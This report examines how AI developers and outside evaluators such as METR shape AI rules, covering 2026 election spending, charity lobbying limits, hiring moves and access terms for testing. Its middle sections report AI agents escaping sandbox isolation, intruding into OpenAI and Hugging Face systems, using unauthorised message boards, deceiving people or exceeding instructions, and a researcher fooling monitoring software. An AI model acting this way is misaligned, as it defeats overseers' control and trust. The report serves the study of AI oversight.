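The most expensive fight was in New York's 12th Congressional District, where the winner of the Democratic primary was likely to take the seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, was the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future made him its first announced target in November 2025. An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as WYSU (2026) reported.

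Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Other totals for the race vary, probably because reporters counted different groups. Sledge found $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records, while Rogelberg (2026) reported $27 million in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

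Bores lost on 23 June by about 5,000 votes. The Information noted that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored Bores's AI bill. Leading the Future kept its target out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of the law it had attacked. In a race this close, $8 million of advertising against Bores could have changed the outcome. But his side spent nearly twice as much and lost, so the result is poor evidence that money decides such contests. Nobody can say how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

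The attack may have mattered more as a warning, since a legislator in another state could reasonably conclude that sponsoring a safety bill would attract millions of dollars in opposition. The attack also mobilised supporters of AI safeguards. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days around the vote, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected.

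#### November's results

After the primaries, both networks mostly stayed out of close races. A few days before election day, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

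NDTV Profit reported that Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole cycle, by its own count, and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. They included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both architects of state AI laws. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled at the time of the report. Many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher win rate does not show that its spending was more effective.

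Leading the Future's spending did not always get its donors what they wanted. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that two committees, one of them the group's Republican arm, spent that sum on Graham's losing Senate campaign in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

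A donor who can't elect a reliable majority may still be able to stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents of regulation therefore need only 41 senators, while supporters need 60, as well as the House and usually the president. The same sum could buy more influence for donors who want no new federal law, even in a year when most voters disagreed with them. But Leading the Future wanted Congress to override state laws, which would also require a majority.

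The two networks also make it harder to treat the leading developers as one interest, because people associated with OpenAI and Anthropic paid for opposing campaigns. The claim by the chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI Action that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" leaves out the tens of millions of dollars that Public First spent. The largest political donations did not result from a lead in AI. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

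Much of the money on the developers' side was personal rather than corporate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle, and Brockman and his wife $50 million. Brockman's wealth depends heavily on OpenAI, while the two investors had made money from many companies before it. In both cases, a successful model can influence elections by making its owners richer, and this can make a developer politically important before it has made any profit.

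### What a charity may spend

An independent evaluator organised as a US charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, may not support or oppose political candidates. It may lobby, but only within limits, whereas a company may spend any amount on lobbying as long as it does not deduct the cost from its taxes.

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The law gives no percentage for "substantial", so a cautious charity may avoid lobbying that it could lawfully do. Section 501(h) lets most charities choose a numerical limit instead. This option is called the expenditure test. The limit depends on how much the charity spends in a year on its charitable purposes, including lobbying. It is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of that spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a maximum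 of $1 million.

For an evaluator that spends $13.6 million a year, the calculation is:

| Part of its spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $12.1 million | 5% | $605,000 |
| **Total: $13.6 million** | | **$830,000** |

The evaluator could devote up to about 6 per cent of its spending to lobbying. No more than a quarter of that limit, or $207,500, could go on "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. It would owe a 25 per cent tax on anything it spent above either limit, and it could lose its tax exemption if its spending averaged more than one and a half times the limit over four years. The overall limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million.

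Anthropic reported spending about $5.6 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, nearly seven times what tax law would let this evaluator spend on lobbying in a full year. The comparison is rough because the evaluator's limit also covers lobbying on state and local legislation, but excludes most contact with agencies.

Several of the things evaluators do best are also outside the limit. A charity can publish nonpartisan research that reaches a conclusion about a bill, provided that it presents the facts fully and fairly and does not directly urge readers to act on the bill. It can also give technical advice to a legislative committee that asks for it in writing. Comments on an agency's proposed rule do not count either, because the limit applies only to lobbying on legislation. If a Senate committee asked in writing for advice on a proposed hacking test, an evaluator could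 explain why the test would miss dangerous models, and the cost would not count toward the evaluator's $830,000 limit. The cost would count if the evaluator's staff approached senators uninvited and asked them to vote for a better test.

The limit is therefore unlikely to be the reason most evaluators stay out of rule-writing. An evaluator could hire several experienced lobbyists for $830,000. If it wanted more, it could support a separate advocacy organisation under section 501(c)(4), like Public First Action, provided that other donors paid for that organisation's unrestricted lobbying. The ban on election activity is a bigger difference. An evaluator whose research supported the RAISE Act could not have spent any money defending Bores, while people who had grown rich from AI models could spend millions on either side.

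### Moves between government, policy bodies and developers

Developers also hire people who have worked on the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, co-led California's working group on frontier AI while he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The group published its final report in June 2025. In September 2026, Cuéllar represented Anthropic at a meeting on AI convened by King Charles. The National identified him as the company's head of global affairs.

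Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, its regional policy leader, to a second royal event late in 2026. He had been chief of staff to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister whose government founded the UK's testing institute in 2023. Sunak took paid advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year.

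People also move from AI developers and evaluators into government. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He had led safety research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. Some former officials join organisations critical of the industry. Amba Kak, who advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI under President Biden, now helps lead the AI Now Institute. She told the Financial Times that AI companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support.

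The argument for letting people move between AI developers and government is that very few people understand frontier models well enough to test or regulate them, and many of them learned by working for a developer. A government that refused to hire from the industry would have trouble staffing a testing institute, and it would also struggle to recruit if it barred its experts from returning to the only employers that build the systems they study. Former employees of a developer may also know which questions a company would prefer not to answer.

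Critics worry that an official who hopes for a job at a developer may avoid offending it, even if no one makes an offer or a request. Officials who have left government keep their friendships there and know which arguments persuade their former colleagues. Frequent moves between government and developers may also lead officials and company staff to share assumptions about which rules are reasonable, so that outsiders' proposals seem naive.

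Cuéllar's case shows how little the order of someone's jobs can prove. His work for Anthropic could have affected the California report only if he had expected or hoped for it while he was writing, and there is no public evidence that he did. He also led the group with two other people. Still, Anthropic gained an executive who knows how the state's advisers reached their conclusions and whom they consulted, and no evaluator is likely to match the salary a developer can offer for that knowledge.

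The argument from scarcity is strong for Christiano, because few people had his experience of studying advanced models. It is weaker when a developer hires a former chief of staff to run its government relations, since many people can explain a company's position on AI but far fewer can get a minister to respond.

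## What evaluators depend on developers for

Even if evaluators could match developers' salaries, they could test an unreleased model only if its developer gave them access. No law requires outside tests, so the developer and evaluator negotiate the terms of each one, and those terms limit what the evaluator can later tell legislators.

### The terms of an outside test

In the earlier example of an invented rule on dangerous cyber capability, a Senate committee asks an evaluator whether a developer's next model could break into a bank's computer systems. If the developer has not invited the evaluator to test that model, the evaluator can discuss only older models that anyone can use. It can propose a test, but the developer can refuse. The committee might learn from the disclosures SB 53 requires that no outsider had tested the model, but it would not learn what a test would have found.

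Once a developer agrees to a test, it chooses which version of the model to hand over. A public version may come with filters that block requests for help with hacking. If every request is refused, the evaluator learns that the filters worked on those requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that filters also hindered METR's analysis of hacking records until OpenAI supplied its GPT-5.6 Sol model without them. METR called this access crucial to its work. Evaluators may also ask to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Without it, they may not notice that a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

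Evaluators often have little time for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days, a quarter of the time that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days.

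A short test weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If testers get a model to break into a simulated bank on the second day, they have shown that it can. If they fail for four days, the model may be incapable of it, or they may have needed more time. The evaluator can then tell the committee only that it found nothing in the time it had, and a developer could quote that as good news.

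A developer will also want evaluators to promise secrecy. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, including which company built it and when it is being tested, and they refer to it by a codename. A METR policy adviser who met the committee during a test might not know about it, and a colleague who did know could not say so.

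Some of this secrecy protects the public as well as the company, since details of a model's hacking ability could help criminals. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Finally, the developer may ask to read the draft. If it can only point out factual errors, the evaluator remains free to publish. A right to remove confidential information gives the developer more control, because almost everything an evaluator learns about an unreleased model is confidential. If that right is unlimited, the developer could in practice stop publication without a formal veto. When the evaluator publishes nothing of its own, the committee has to rely on the system card, the developer's report on its new model, which may contain few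 details about the methods behind the results.

Developers have most of the bargaining power, though Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, slightly overstated it when he told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer that wants a respected outsider's name on its safety claims needs the evaluator to accept its terms, and a public refusal could embarrass it. But an evaluator that refuses loses its chance to learn anything about the model.

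### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got unusually good terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The report is about the danger that AI agents working inside a company might intentionally cause harm there. Most outside evaluators test one model shortly before its release, which can be long after the developer's own staff started using it. METR instead examined the models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and the safeguards around them.

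According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used AI agents. The companies also described their monitoring systems, privately reported some incidents of bad behaviour, and shared facts about how they built their models. METR could also read the models' chains of thought.

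METR combined this information with its own tests. It used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, and played the part of a misbehaving model. With only modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software that Anthropic used on its agents. However, the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had.

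METR learned that, because of their design, none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads this writing therefore has a good chance of noticing a plot. An outsider with access only to the public products would have had difficulty establishing this about the models.

METR reached three main conclusions:

- Agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.
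- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work, or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

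Publication was complicated enough that METR hired lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), who advised it on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR said that the companies had no editorial control, in a thread about the arrangement that Backlist reproduces in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

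A company could therefore keep a fact out of the public report but could not rewrite the conclusions. This is much better for the evaluator than giving the company a general right to edit. If a company refused to release the evidence behind a conclusion, METR could keep the conclusion, but a legislator would have to take it partly on trust. A legislator who wanted the full assessment of a particular company would have to ask for a private report.

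METR says its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The resulting report is probably the best example so far of developers' cooperation producing something a legislator could use, because it covers several companies and describes both what their agents could do and what they could not. METR still relied on the companies' own statements for some of the evidence, including that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. The report also covers only companies that agreed to take part.

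### Six days at OpenAI

The terms were tighter when METR investigated an accident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside review. Two METR staff members and a METR contractor carried it out. The contractor was a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. The team was due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, and it spent six days there in total.

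METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed this much because it had around 1,300 records of agents' work to read, many of them millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The investigators had few ways to check because they were working on OpenAI's premises and relying on one of the company's models to investigate the others.

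OpenAI also set the review's formal period, 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything METR saw dated from 7 July or later. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The review covered neither the earlier use of the message boards nor the later intrusion. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the bad behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

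The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what outside investigators need after an incident like this, and The Decoder summarised that view. The table compares the main items with what METR received.

| What METR said investigators need | What METR received from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
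| Complete records of the agents' work, or the environments to reconstruct it | About 1,300 records with the agents' reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI explained the most important gap by saying that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The records were incomplete at least partly because of a technical accident. METR still estimated that it had seen just over 90 per cent of what the agents did on their main message board during the week of the attack.

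OpenAI had more control over the text than the four companies had over the Frontier Risk Report. METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the review, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and METR had to paraphrase some of the rest. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not, except in cases marked in the text.

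METR acknowledged in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing the influence, because readers could not have detected it from the text. The admission is also good evidence that a developer can influence an evaluator's wording without asking for anything, because the developer is free to refuse access next time.

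Critics objected to the arrangement more than to METR's work. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argued that outsiders can examine AI systems just as they examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. METR thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set an excellent precedent by bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still going on. Both views can be right, because OpenAI gave METR access that the law did not require.

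### Questions a senator could not get answered

Two weeks after METR's review came out, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited it in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But much of the letter concerned matters that METR had been unable to examine.

Blumenthal relied on a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. METR's own account supports the complaint about the data, though the formal period was longer. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and whether they had seen complete logs for the whole operation. He also asked about nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website and attributed to OpenAI's agents. METR could have told the senator what access it had, but its review didn't cover the other sites the agents used, so he had to ask OpenAI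 about those.

According to Fortune (2026), Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the incident to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. An evaluator with a wider scope might have been able to answer their questions.

The way developers build a model can also affect the evidence available to evaluators. Blumenthal points out in his letter that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" than earlier models, and that safety researchers had warned that changes to its design might make a similar investigation harder. Much of what METR learned in August came from reading what the agents had written to themselves. If later models do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read, evaluators would learn less even from complete access to the models' records.

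METR's president, Chris Painter, still gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about the incident and similar risks across the industry. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. So OpenAI did not cut off METR's access after an unflattering report. This counts against the idea that evaluators must keep quiet to keep their access, though one case can't show that developers never retaliate.

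### How much money evaluators have

METR has grown quickly. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with a total of $13.6 million for 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier grant, which brought it about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND.

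The funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, another measurement group, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR's budget is unlikely to be typical of them.

These sums are tiny compared with what developers take in. At its third-quarter rate, Meta takes in $71 million about every two and a half hours. But METR raised more in six months than the $54 million that Leading the Future is known to have spent on the midterm elections the same year. A shortage of money is therefore no longer a good explanation for what METR, in particular, cannot do. METR could have paid for the $400,000 of computing it accepted from OpenAI, which was less than 1 per cent of its new commitments, but only OpenAI could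 supply the records of the July incident.

METR gets its money from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small part coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it does use free computing from developers, and it disclosed in one report that this and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". People disagree about who should pay evaluators in place of developers, but METR would still need access to developers' models even if someone else paid for its computing.

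### Doubts about the evaluators

Evaluators also have to persuade officials that they are independent. Maria Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes.

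Criticism of METR has focused on personal ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a former government official who founded the organisation where METR began and has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

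METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing answers the suggestion that the investigator's husband was overseeing OpenAI during the review, but leaves open how METR will handle the connection in later work on OpenAI. METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

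An evaluator with friends at a developer might be too lenient, while one convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe might exaggerate its findings. METR's published work is not obviously biased in either direction, since the Frontier Risk Report both warns about rogue agents and states what those agents could not do. But readers who can't see the underlying evidence can do little to check for either error. Restricted access therefore makes it harder for evaluators to answer doubts about their independence.

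Governments hire from developers because expertise is scarce. The same scarcity makes it hard to find testers without ties to developers, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR. Commercial firms have a different kind of conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. Accenture already had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. If officials rule out everyone with a connection to a developer, they may have to rely on people who can't do the tests or on the developers themselves. One White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, and the administration favoured having the industry police itself.

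Evaluators also need developers' employees to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them linked the dismissals to contact with evaluators. OpenAI denied the link, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI's denial is true, other employees might say less to outside investigators if they believe the claim.

Government can demand information from evaluators as well as developers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has reportedly demanded testimony from METR. Compelled testimony could give officials facts that a developer had kept out of a published report. It could also make developers more careful about what they let evaluators see, as long as that access is voluntary.

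## Whether influence over rules requires building frontier models

A developer has its own models, revenue to spend on policy work and officials who listen to it, while an evaluator has to ask developers for access to their models. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes therefore think that a safety-minded group should build frontier models itself, so that it has influence when governments write the rules. If they are right, an evaluator such as METR could do more to improve safety rules by building models that compete with OpenAI's than by testing OpenAI's models.

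### The argument in steps

People mostly make this argument in conversation or in passing, so any full version is a reconstruction. It could run as follows:

1. Officials who write AI rules pay more attention to major developers than to small companies, researchers or campaigners.
2. A safety-minded developer will use that attention to get better rules than officials would otherwise write.
3. Those better rules remove more risk than the developer adds by speeding up AI.
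4. People who want safer AI therefore have good reason to build frontier models, or to help a safety-minded company build them.

In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the policy writer Leicht explains the first premise: "To stay relevant to any conversation, a company has to stay at the frontier". He adds that this is particularly true of a company without a tech giant's market value, which suggests that size can partly replace a technical lead. He also says that people in policy circles privately reason about a proposed law that "if Anthropic is on board, it can’t be that toxic".

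Anthropic defends staying at the frontier on broader grounds. Its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and responsible developers would "lose their ability to do safety research ...".

The seat-at-the-table argument is easy to confuse with the "race to the top", an idea associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a race to the top, a company shows that it can be both safe and commercially successful, and its competitors copy it. Amodei expects customers, job applicants and regulators to push them to do so. Suppose Anthropic adds a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If OpenAI adds a similar filter because customers have started to ask for one, that is a race to the top, and it doesn't require any contact between Anthropic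 and officials. If Anthropic tells senators that the filter is affordable and they make it compulsory, Anthropic has used its seat at the table. Imitation by rivals is therefore evidence of a race to the top, but it doesn't support the seat-at-the-table argument.

### How much attention a frontier developer gets

The interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that leading developers get attention, but the argument also requires Anthropic to get the rules it wants, and its record on this is mixed. According to Leicht, Anthropic was the only major company that did not reject California's SB 1047 outright, but its attempt at a compromise failed. It then supported SB 53, which became law, though Leicht suspects that the bill would have succeeded without the company's support. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that discussions about safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal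 level".

Officials find it hard to ignore a company with a frontier model, but some of their attention is hostile. For example, the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model. Leicht mentions that the White House left Anthropic out of a high-level AI event and that David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, repeatedly criticised the company in public.

A developer, unlike an evaluator, can accept a rule on its own behalf. When a company that would be subject to a testing law tells senators that it can accept the law, other companies find it harder to claim that the law would ruin the industry. An evaluator could estimate the cost of compliance, but its estimate would be less persuasive than a company's consent.

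Opponents can dismiss this consent as self-interest, and Leicht thinks the problem goes beyond any one bill. A frontier developer can see how people misuse its models, so it is well placed to report a near miss before a disaster happens. It also has a commercial reason not to exaggerate, since news that its product is dangerous may drive customers away. But once the company campaigns for a particular law, the law's opponents suspect it of picking its most alarming findings to help the campaign. They discount what it publishes, which gives it a reason to publish something even more alarming. When Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding tool in a cyberattack, critics attacked its motives. Leicht does not believe that Anthropic was spreading fear on purpose, but he doubts that its honesty makes much difference to people who already distrust it.

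He recommended that Anthropic engage less in politics so that people would keep trusting its evidence. Anthropic instead became more politically active in 2026, making two gifts of $20 million to Public First Action. Evaluators also face doubts about their motives, but they have no models to sell and usually no bills to promote, so sceptical officials have less reason to discount their findings. Building a frontier model may therefore reduce a group's influence in this respect.

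### What a company under commercial pressure asks for

The second premise holds only if a safety-minded company stays safety-minded when it talks to governments. Critics doubt this because training a frontier model costs so much that the company needs investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. A law that could delay the next model by three months threatens that return. The company's policy staff know who pays their salaries, so they don't need orders to oppose such a law, and they may never propose a rule that would seriously hurt sales. Critics often cite OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back within days, after employees and Microsoft, the company's main investor, pressed for his return.

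Anthropic's recent requests are some evidence against this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company at first asked mainly for transparency, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have missed them. In 2025 it supported SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for stricter rules. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

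Commercial self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why a leading developer would ask for officials to have the power to block releases, since its own models would be among the first they could block. Amodei also promised substantial financial backing for the proposal, which a company would have less reason to do if it were asking only because the law was unlikely to pass. But the request also serves Anthropic's interests, because a rule that binds every major developer protects a careful company from rivals who would otherwise skip the tests, and Anthropic has enough revenue to pay for the tests easily.

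Commercial pressure is more visible in which measures a company's staff consider reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's framework, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he wants the "most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". His strategic reason is that burdensome measures with small benefits would turn people against safety work in general. He may well be right, but someone who reasons this way will rarely ask a legislature for a rule that would heavily burden their employer, however sincerely they care about safety.

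Whether Anthropic improves a rule also depends on what officials would have written without it. Leicht places the company between safety organisations, which want more regulation, and the rest of the industry, which wants less. Anthropic's advice probably makes a law stricter if legislators would otherwise have followed OpenAI or Meta, but it makes the law weaker if they would have followed the safety organisations. In the second case, approval from a safety-minded company may even give legislators an excuse not to regulate further.

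### Whether better rules outweigh faster AI

A new frontier developer hires researchers, publishes discoveries and gives its rivals someone to catch up with, so dangerous AI may arrive sooner. The usual reply is that another company would have taken its place, but that argument was weaker a few years ago. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Google and the large Chinese companies were much more hesitant than OpenAI to spend heavily on large language models. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and critics argue that this work did far more to start the race early than anything Anthropic did later. By 2026, with OpenAI, Google, Meta and others competing at or near the frontier, Anthropic's disappearance would probably have slowed progress much less. Its founders can fairly say that rivals would now replace most of its work, though some of them helped create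 that competition.

An invented calculation shows how much depends on this reply. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 per cent if a certain safety-minded company never started. The company's seat at the table raises the chance that a safety law passes by 20 percentage points, and the law would cut the danger by 5 per cent of its size. The company then removes, on average,

10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.1 percentage points of risk.

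Suppose also that the company's research would make dangerous AI arrive six months sooner if nobody else did the same work, and that each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. The table shows what happens if rivals would have done none, most or nearly all of that work anyway.

| Share rivals would have done anyway | Months brought forward | Risk added (points) | Risk removed (points) | Net effect |
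|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 more risk |
| Five-sixths | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No change |
| Eleven-twelfths | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 less risk |

The figures in the table are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true values. With these numbers, the share of the work that rivals would have done determines the result. Even if the support of the company in the first row made a bill with no chance of passing certain to pass, the company would remove only 0.5 points of risk while adding 0.6. With the influence assumed in the table, it would break even only if the law cut the danger by 30 per cent instead of 5. The transparency laws that Anthropic has helped to pass are unlikely to do that much.

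The calculation's figure of 20 percentage points also depends on an unstated assumption that nobody else would do the company's policy work if the company didn't exist. If an evaluator could have raised the law's chances by 15 points without building anything, building a frontier model would add only 5 points. The risk removed would fall to 0.025 points, and the company would make things worse in all three rows. The case for building therefore depends on how much outsiders can achieve, and METR has achieved more than the argument would suggest.

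### How an evaluator's idea spread

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, was trying to work out what developers should do with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Painter (2025) says in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that METR formulated the first version of an answer with advice from Paul Christiano and others. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time only in 2025, says he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

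The idea was a conditional promise, which became the core of frontier safety frameworks. If a model passes a danger threshold before the required safeguards are ready, the developer stops until they are. One such threshold is the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Painter thinks this helped people who disagreed about the future of AI to agree on a policy. Someone who thinks such capabilities are decades away can easily accept the promise, because they don't expect it to take effect until then.

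Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it did so in collaboration with METR. A week later, METR set out the general proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It said it had been consulting with several parties and expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". It wanted the policies to be a first step towards regulation.

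Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies promised governments that they would write policies with capability thresholds and matching safeguards. Painter said in early 2025 that as many as 20 companies had signed, and that some were publishing their policies that week. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by late 2025, more than half of them that year. This timing suggests that the Seoul promise did at least as much to spread the practice as Anthropic's example, which OpenAI and Google had followed much earlier.

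METR supplied the structure and a good deal of advice, but the companies filled in nearly everything that determines how strict a framework is.

| Part of the framework | What METR contributed | What each company decided |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | The link between a capability, a set of safeguards and a halt | Whether to make the promise, and in what words |
| Dangers covered | Reasons for including particular dangers, such as automated AI research | Which dangers to include and where to set each threshold |
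| Tests | Evaluations of AI agents, and advice on other tests and testers | Which tests to run and what the results meant |
| Security against theft | Comparisons of what other companies had promised | How much security to pay for |
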